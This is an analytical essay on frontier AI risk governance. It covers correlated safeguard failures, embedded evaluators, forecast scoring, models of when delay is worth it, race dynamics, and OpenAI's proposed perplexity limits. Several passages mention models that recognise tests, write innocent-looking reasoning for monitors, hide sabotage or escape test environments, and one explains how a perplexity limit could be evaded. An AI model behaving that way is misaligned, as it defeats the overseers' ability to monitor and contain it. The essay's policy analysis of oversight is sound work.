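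Developers who admit doubt about an estimate should also adjust the estimate. If a developer puts the chance of a disaster at one in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that the argument behind that figure is mistaken and the true figure is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. A developer who lists that possibility under "limitations" but still reports one in 100,000 has left it out of the estimate.

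Developers also reply that they do not depend on any single safeguard. If three layers each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time (0.1³). This is why a company can be fairly relaxed about a classifier that misses one attack in ten.

The chance that all three layers fail is much higher if they share a weakness. Suppose that 2% of the time something defeats all three at once, and that otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance that they all fail is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness lowers this only to about 2.0%, while halving the chance of a shared failure to 1% lowers it to about 1.1%. A developer in this position should look for weaknesses its layers share before it builds another layer.

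Safeguards for frontier models may share several weaknesses. A model that recognises a test may behave well in an alignment evaluation and also write innocent-looking reasoning for its monitor. Someone who steals a model's weights can avoid most safeguards. Developers also sometimes remove layers. If they switch off two of the three layers for a hacking test, the failure rate is 10% rather than 0.1%.

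Developers could measure this by recording what every layer does in each test attack, even after one layer has stopped it. In 1,000 attacks under the assumptions above, each layer would fail about 118 times. All the layers would fail together in about 21 attacks, compared with about two if they failed independently at the same rate. Developers who recorded only a separate pass rate for each layer would miss this difference.

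### Holding models back at a cost

Amodei also points to sacrifices, writing in his November essay that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the six-week delay to the next model "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI gave up a launch when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

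Such decisions are better evidence than statements, because a company that cared only about revenue would not make them. They also count against a claim by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Index's panel, who said in July that companies were planning to release new systems even when that was demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI did not do so with GPT-6.1 Astra, and it had not announced a lasting policy change that would make this case an exception.

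Sacrifices such as holding back a model answer the charge that developers are greedy better than the charge that they are overconfident. A company holds a model back because it has noticed a problem, but the charge of overconfidence is mainly about problems it has not noticed. Anthropic, for example, was unaware of its classifier gap for eleven months and paused nothing over it during that time.

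### Letting outsiders check

Outside checks can find problems that developers have missed. An embedded evaluator works inside a company, usually in its offices, with nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as the company's own risk assessors. METR first tried this in March 2026, when one person spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial found several weaknesses nobody had known about. If one visitor can do this in three weeks, the company had been too confident in that system, and embedded evaluation is worth having.

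Anthropic made the arrangement ongoing in October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the company designs its models. Charnock and colleagues would go further and have developers give evaluators anything they ask for, unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the developer should explain. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies are holding back some of the promised access partly to protect trade secrets.

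Evaluators also need to be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic accepts that they should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. It compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners represent a regulator and banks cannot refuse them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and invited it in.

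METR has fairly strong rights to publish its findings, but others have weaker ones. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, though it can remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Organisations at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

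Even narrow redactions can limit what readers can verify. In a separate project, METR reported in November on the speed of Anthropic's development. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic "redacted a lot" from that report and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details could show rivals how to go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy, but readers then have to trust METR's estimate instead of checking it.

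Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would then have to state which recommendations it will adopt, and evaluators could take serious unresolved concerns to its board and eventually to a government body. Without the last step, an evaluator who finds a dangerous model can publish a warning but cannot stop anyone from using the model.

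Audit teams are also limited by their size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. METR and Redwood had this problem at OpenAI, where they had to rely on AI agents to read the records of other AI agents. Six people can still do a great deal by testing a few important claims hard, but a clean report would then cover only those claims. More staff would not help with questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as whether a model that behaves well in all available tests would also behave well outside those tests.

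### Choices and dice

Amodei's broadest answer is that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He thinks critics misunderstand the kind of risk involved, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

He is right that the risk is not fixed. A developer that monitors its agents is safer than one that does not, and a critic who gives both the same chance of disaster is ignoring useful evidence. But people can estimate risks that depend on choices. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from his record and those of similar drivers, even though he can lower that chance by driving carefully. It is also uncertain how likely Anthropic and its rivals are to make the right choices.

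Amodei's argument also makes the record of mistakes more important. If safety depends on careful work, as he argues, then a test environment accidentally connected to the internet and a classifier with an unnoticed gap are direct evidence about the risk. They might be minor if disaster depended instead on some deep fact about intelligence.

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. Amodei has promised to stop if that belief changes, but the promise would be much more useful if Anthropic published the evidence that would trigger it. Outsiders could then judge whether the evidence had appeared, without waiting for Amodei to change his mind. One possible trigger is a model that repeatedly hides sabotage from the company's best monitors even after retraining.

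### A record that others could score

If a developer registered its forecasts of a model's failure rates before release, outsiders would have one way to check its calibration. Developers can also be overconfident about their safeguards and their own company, so the record would have to cover those beliefs too.

Anthropic would first have to state its risk estimates in numbers instead of words. "Low" could mean one in 1,000 a year to one reader and one in 50 to another, and the company could move from "very low" to "low" without anyone knowing how much its estimate had changed. It would also give probabilities for less-than-catastrophic events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. For containment, it would publish how many test environments it ran, how confident it was in each, and how many an independent audit found to be open.

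The choice of scoring rule matters when failures are rare. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that an environment would hold and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it held and 0 if it leaked. The log score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both. The table shows the scores of three developers. Each ran 100 environments, five of which leaked.

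| Stated confidence in each environment | Leaks the developer should expect | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.048 | 0.199 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.049 | 0.240 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.346 |

The developer that claimed 99.9% understated the leak rate by a factor of 50, yet its Brier score is hardly worse than that of the developer that got the rate right. The log score penalises this error much more heavily, so it is the better measure for safeguards that a company says almost never fail.

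Companies have a reason to avoid publishing such numbers. If a developer wrote that there was a 5% chance of a serious incident and the incident happened, the figure would probably appear in a lawsuit. An embedded evaluator could reduce this problem by keeping the forecasts confidential, checking them against the outcomes and publishing only the scores. The evaluator would also have to report any forecast that the company later tried to withdraw.

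## How much delay is a reduction in risk worth?

Even a developer with perfectly calibrated forecasts would have to decide how long to wait for a lower risk. Two people who agree on every fact about a model may still disagree about whether to release it, because they weigh the downsides of delay differently.

The simplest way to compare the two costs is to count lives. Delay is worth it when

Δp × L > T × B

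where Δp is the fall in the chance of disaster, L is the number of people a disaster would kill, T is the length of the delay in years, and B is the number of lives AI would save each year.

Suppose AI would save 5 million lives a year and a disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive. A year's delay would lead to 5 million more deaths, or 0.0625% of 8 billion, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.0625 percentage points. If AI would instead prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, the delay would have to lower the chance by more than 0.75 points.

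A delay cannot remove more risk than exists, so someone who expects AI to end nearly all deaths and puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% should refuse a year's delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. Someone with the same expectation who puts the chance of disaster at 10% should accept the delay if it removes at least about a thirteenth of the risk.

| Input | Figure in the examples | How well anyone knows it |
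|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a disaster | 8 billion | The world's population is well known, but most disasters would kill far fewer people |
| Lives saved each year | 5 million or 60 million | The first figure is invented, and the second is a ceiling |
| Fall in the chance of disaster | More than 0.0625 or 0.75 points | Nobody can measure changes this small |
| Length of the delay | One year | The developer can choose it, but may not keep to it |

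How long it is worth waiting depends heavily on the guess about how many lives AI would save each year. If the chance of disaster starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 1 percentage point of risk, the second 0.9, and so on. Waiting is then worthwhile for three years if AI would save 60 million lives a year, which leaves the risk at about 7%, and for 27 years if it would save 5 million.

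Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model looks easy to justify under this rule. Even if it held up all of AI's benefits for six weeks, it would only have to lower the chance of disaster by 0.007 percentage points in the first case and 0.09 in the second. If that chance starts at 1%, six weeks of security work would have to remove between 1/140 and 1/12 of it. That seems possible, though nobody could confirm afterwards that the work had done so.

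### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts years of life rather than lives, so a child who gains 70 years counts for more than a patient who gains five. He includes only people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 more years of life. Launching it now gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

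Few people who want a delay for safety work face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. In its basic form, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety work cuts the risk by a fixed fraction g each year, so the risk decays at the rate r = −ln(1 − g). Rearranging his formula shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

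(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

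Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, which overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At that rate, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Using the lower rate, the highest risk at which launching today is best falls from 19% to about 6% in the second row. The correction matters less for long delays, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged.

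*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also adds refinements, such as giving less weight to distant years and to extra years in an already long life. Its tables include a version with both, in which life after success is also twice as good. In that version, the best wait is 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best wait is 8.4 years.

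Bostrom also considers a case where safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows as they run out of easier problems. He therefore favours developing the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. This supports a check before release more than a halt today. But the developer would have to contain the system throughout the pause, and OpenAI failed to contain much weaker systems in 2026.

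In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss.

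In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that Bostrom's first model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to certain death for 97% of people and 1,400-year lives for the rest. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Others objected that the powerful might keep the longer lives for themselves, or that a badly controlled superintelligence could leave people in conditions worse than death. Several thought that research on ageing might extend lives without superintelligence.

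Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would justify a longer wait. He replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he would not endorse that view as the whole truth. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, and he explicitly declines to recommend a policy in his paper. But because his tables rest on that one view, a government that cares about its citizens' grandchildren cannot use them to set launch dates.

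### Jones on growth and extinction

In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the 10% gain outweighs it. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, so society should never start using AI. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

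As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so eventually even a 1% risk is too high. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
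| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Economists use all three values, so they could agree on everything about AI and still differ sixteenfold over the acceptable risk.

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once. With γ at 2, it should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in exchange for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer life therefore justifies far more risk than wealth does, which fits Bostrom's results. Expected economic growth is a weak reason to hurry, and the argument for speed depends mostly on how much AI would improve medicine and how soon.

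Jones acknowledges leaving out the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. Correcting it made a pause the recommended choice in some cases where it had not been before.

### The value of waiting to learn

Delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a model safer. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore. They found that a planner who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to develop it than one who ignores that prospect. Economists call the difference quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, cannot undo the action and has a chance to learn.

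Suppose there is a 1% chance that a finished model would kill everyone if released. A year of study would not change the model, but if the model is dangerous, the study would have a four in five chance of revealing it. If the developer withholds the model when the study finds it dangerous, the chance of disaster falls to 0.2%. That reduction of 0.8 percentage points would save 64 million lives on average, slightly more than would be lost in a year's delay even if AI would prevent every death.

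The study has no value if the developer would release the model regardless of the findings. Bostrom makes the same point about safety tests, which help only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A developer that promises to wait should therefore state what question it will try to answer and what result would stop the release. Without either, it may learn very little from waiting six months.

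Waiting to learn more about a model's risks is worth more before publishing its weights than before offering it on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still withdraw it. Delay also does irreversible harm, because people who die during it cannot benefit from a later release. But society can still release the model after a delay, whereas it could not recover from extinction.

### Future people, and who takes the risk

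Extinction would also prevent every later generation. Counting one more generation of 8 billion people doubles the loss and halves the break-even figures for a year's delay, to about 0.03 and 0.375 percentage points. Counting thousands of generations makes almost any real reduction in risk worth a year's delay.

Jones finds an apparent exception. In his model, people who give more weight to the future should accept a risk of over 90% if AI would permanently halve the death rate, because every later generation would live longer. But his model compares using AI with never using it. After a year's delay, nearly all those later generations would still get the longer lives, so the result doesn't count against a short delay.

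Someone who cares about the future has a better reason to worry about delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that waiting exposes humanity for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that superintelligence might reduce. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay reduces the total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same trade-off and was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

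Adding up lives also leaves out who gains and who loses. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should accept more risk for higher living standards. Both conclusions assume that the benefits would reach these people. A dying patient in a country without good hospitals might bear the same risk as everyone else and never get any resulting treatment. A company's owners collect the profits from an early release but share the danger with 8 billion others, so it will be in their interest to release too soon.

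### When delay does not lower the risk

All these calculations assume that people use the time well. McAleese warns of a hardware overhang, in which computing power keeps growing while development is paused, so that AI advances abruptly when work resumes. Bostrom adds that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret or military projects, or produce paperwork without making AI safer. A rival might also release its system first.

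These dangers apply mostly to long, broad pauses. A developer that holds back one finished model for three months to repair its monitoring creates little overhang and needs no new enforcement agency. The case for that delay depends on whether the repair works, and outsiders can check that more easily than they can check a forecast of extinction.

### Two forms of the precautionary principle

When nobody can estimate the risk, some people appeal to the precautionary principle instead of a calculation. Under the weak form of the principle, uncertainty about a serious or irreversible harm is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Governments adopted a version of this in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. The strong form forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

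Taken literally, the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both release and delay, so it cannot guide the choice between them. Delay could cause deaths or serious harm among patients who would have benefited from the model, and nobody can show that withholding it is safe. Supporters of the principle could limit it to harms that humanity could never recover from, which would exclude most of the harms of delay. That version is more defensible, but someone who thinks AI would prevent other extinction risks could still use it to argue for either release or delay.

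Affirmative safety avoids some of this trouble because it lets regulators accept some risk. They could consider the downsides of delay when they decide how much risk to accept, though the published proposals contain little guidance on how to do this.

The weak form remains usable because it already requires precautions to be cost-effective. It would rule out a developer's argument that monitoring its agents is unnecessary until someone proves they are dangerous. It would also support a short delay to answer a question that matters for the release. It is much less helpful for judging a ten-year pause, because whether such a pause is cost-effective depends on the same unknown numbers as the rule about lives.

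## Can one developer hold back alone?

A developer that delays a model cannot count on its rivals to wait too. Leading companies often give this as a reason not to slow down alone. If a careful company holds back, a less careful one may release first, which could put everyone in more danger. This argument applies even if the careful company isn't seeking profit.

### When waiting backfires

Suppose a careful company could release a model now with a 2% risk of catastrophe. More safety work would cut the risk to 1%, but in the meantime a rival might release its own model, which carries a 3% risk. Suppose also that only the first release matters, perhaps because the first system of its kind determines whether people stay in control. If q is the chance that the rival gets there first, the total risk from waiting is

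(1 − q) × 1% + q × 3% = 1% + q × 2%

This is below 2%, the risk of releasing now, as long as q is below 50%. More generally, waiting lowers the total risk when

q < (r_now − r_wait) / (r_rival − r_wait)

where each r is the risk of the release in question. The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is. If the rival's model carried an 11% risk, the careful company should wait only if q were below 10%. If it carried 2%, waiting could not raise the risk even if the rival was certain to get ahead.

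q depends on the size of the company's lead. In November 2026 Amodei said that American AI companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He was explaining why a six-week delay was substantial, so he had some reason to describe the gaps as small. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

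To turn Amodei's estimate into values of q, suppose an American rival is equally likely to be ready at any point in the next six months, and a Chinese rival at any point in the next 12 months. The table treats each rival separately.

| Time needed to cut the risk to 1% | Total risk with an American rival | Total risk with a Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.5% (q = 25%) | 1.25% (q = 12.5%) |
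| Three months | 2% (q = 50%) | 1.5% (q = 25%) |
| Six months | 3% (q = 100%) | 2% (q = 50%) |

In both cases, a six-week delay is safer than releasing now, but a six-month delay is not. Waiting is riskier when there are several rivals. If five rivals each have an independent 13% chance of getting ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

The result changes if each release, not just the first, carries a separate risk and the rival will release its model regardless. The total risk is then about 4.9% if the careful company releases now (1 − 0.98 × 0.97) and about 4.0% if it waits (1 − 0.99 × 0.97). Waiting is better however fast the rival is, unless an early release would help people defend themselves against the rival's model. The incidents of 2026 fit this case of separate risks better, because one company's agents attacking other people's computers did not stop another's from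 doing the same. The race argument therefore applies better to a future system that could permanently take control than to the models on sale in 2026.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in situations where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. This fits the example, since a company with a small lead faces a high q. But if a few months is not a significant lead, Amodei's estimate implies that the old pledge would rarely apply. It would also lapse when the race was closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

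OpenAI's exception requires a rival to have released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and outsiders can see a release. Anthropic's condition is harder to check because it depends on how close a competitor's unfinished model is, which outsiders can't see.

Critics reply that every company can make the race argument at once. Suppose two equally careful companies each have a model that carries a 2% risk now and would carry 1% after more work. Each wrongly believes that the other's release would carry a 3% risk, and thinks the other will probably get ahead. So both hurry, and the world takes a 2% risk instead of a 1% risk. Each company's haste also gives the other more reason to expect to lose the race.

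Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic's own race to superintelligence pushes others to race. Amodei defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices can succeed commercially and competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz answers that a company could set this example from second place. He is probably right about hiring, at least while the company remains close enough to the front to attract the same people.

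Both companies have held back alone for short periods. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, and Anthropic said it would extend its six-week delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. According to WPXI, Anthropic's shares, which had been trading only since 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay, because buyers may have been reacting to something else. Neither delay was long enough to use up a lead of several months, so neither shows what a company would do if waiting meant falling behind.

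### Proposals for moving together

Coordination would weaken the race argument by making it less likely that a rival gets ahead while others wait. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, backed by a new international organisation. AI company employees have also called for joint action in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

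Amodei set out three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because a company has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone inside the rival can check it. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination in the second step would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to delay better models could look like a violation even if its purpose was safety.

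The Indian Express reported that Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. That delay is longer than the lead over China he described in November. If only American companies slowed down for that long, Chinese developers would probably pass them. Amodei therefore also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He argues that these would protect the American lead and let companies be more careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

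But the controls that protect a slowdown among democracies make an agreement with China harder. According to Alberto, China's Global Times newspaper called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI through technological barriers. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Other developers were more supportive but mostly vague. Altman agreed with the call for pacing, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about models that escape during tests or help build their successors, since both can happen without a release.

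### What OpenAI's common limits would measure

OpenAI made the most specific proposal so far on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI.

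Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's total loss on a text is the sum of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability it gave to each one. Log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, is the total loss divided by the number of tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Lower values are better for all three measures. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a short text, its total loss is about 4.16, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4.

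The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with different levels. The middle column of the table converts each figure into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
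| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Further major abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki thinks such small changes matter because pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence, which later methods mainly bring out. He acknowledges that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it. A limit just above that range would therefore be a guess about where the next surprise might come. That is a weakness, but it also means the limit could cover dangers nobody has named, which ordinary capability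 thresholds cannot.

He also thinks the limits are urgent. He wrote that AI-assisted research could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. AI would probably help with monitoring too, but he doubts it would help enough for monitoring to keep up.

His example of a milestone that would lift the first limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are becoming less reliable. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman also put monitoring first in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They also want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. These limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that shared standards would let progress continue without penalising more cautious companies, and complain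 that OpenAI often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

A "successor" to today's monitors still needs a pass mark, such as the share of staged sabotage it has to catch. Developers should agree on the mark before any of them reaches the limit, because a company held there would have a strong commercial reason to declare its new monitor good enough.

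### Problems with perplexity

Developers split text into tokens differently, which changes a model's log-perplexity, its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one developer splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, the first model's log-perplexity is 0.90 and the second's is 0.75. On OpenAI's scale, the first looks about as good as GPT-4, while the second looks slightly better than the model that answered open problems in mathematics.

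This could matter in practice because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that the company had not proposed a specific rule and that an adjustment would be easy. They are right about the adjustment, since dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens gives 0.225 for both models if the text has 4,000 characters.

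Developers would also need to use the same text. They differ in both test data and training data, as Pachocki acknowledged in a passage quoted by the Indian newspaper Mint. An outside body could hold a secret text so that no developer could train on it.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is above zero because no model can predict every token with certainty. If it is 0.60, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.80 removes a third of the avoidable loss, but one from 0.70 to 0.65 removes half. Improvements near the minimum may therefore be larger than they look, so later limits might have to be much closer together than the first ones.

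*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity score isn't always more accurate either. Imagine ten questions with two possible answers each. One model gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so it always picks correctly, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. Another gives the right answer 99% on eight questions and 40% on the other two. It gets those two wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.19 because it gave the right answer such a high probability on the other eight.

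The most serious problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Learning to reason in steps greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that OpenAI's figures show little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might not have stopped GPT-5.2.

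Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a limit would miss. He compared the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusted for differences in tokens, with their scores on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The plausible range for that percentage is 35% to 75%.

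If the same is true of closed models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress, so a two-year limit would still allow about one year's normal progress. Ivanov is not sure the result would carry over to closed frontier models, particularly if a limit left post-training as the only way to improve them. Developers would then probably spend more on post-training, which would make the slowdown smaller. A smaller slowdown may still be worth having, but any agreement would need the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions.

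A developer could also raise its score on purpose to evade a perplexity limit. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a developer could alter a model with a log-perplexity of 0.69 so that it gave one token in every 1,000 a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, which would raise the score to about 0.74 and leave the model almost as useful. Evaluators with access to the training process might notice this, but a company that only published its scores could hide it. Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks perplexity would be harder to game than most alternatives.

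Replying to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman objected to limits on what models can do, however that is measured. He argued that researchers would keep finding better training methods while a limit was in place, so models could improve suddenly once it was lifted or a rival stole the methods. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use. But a cap on computing power does not account for more efficient training, while perplexity captures efficiency gains in pretraining.

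A common limit would also shrink the leader's advantage. A company that reached 0.70 first would have to stop while a company at 0.80 kept improving. By the time the milestone was met, several companies might be waiting at the limit, and any that wanted to delay further would face a much higher q than before. Pachocki hopes for a series of limits, and developers would need to agree on the second before they lifted the first.

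### Signs that coordination is holding

Neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned another developer agreeing to the limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could further the goals of the voluntary White House Accord. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores even if outsiders cannot yet compare them between companies. Publication would be an encouraging sign because it would give competitors useful information.

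If a company stopped at the limit with a rival close behind, and evaluators confirmed that it had not continued in secret, that would be better evidence of restraint than a signature, because an agreement doesn't constrain anyone until somebody reaches the limit. The rival's response would also matter. If other developers brought forward their training runs whenever one company paused, they would be treating its restraint as an opportunity. Companies plan large runs months ahead, so outsiders would need internal records to tell whether a pause had changed anybody's plans.

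A voluntary agreement is more likely to break as more companies join. If each of five companies has a 90% chance of keeping its promise for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59%. Amodei wants legislation for a similar reason. He argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

Companies could strengthen a voluntary agreement by each promising to stop at the limit as long as named rivals also stopped and evaluators confirmed it. This promise would replace their existing exceptions, which reserve the right to relax safeguards if a rival does. No member would then fall behind another by keeping its word. A developer outside the agreement could still get ahead, so the members would have to decide beforehand how close an outsider could come before they resumed.

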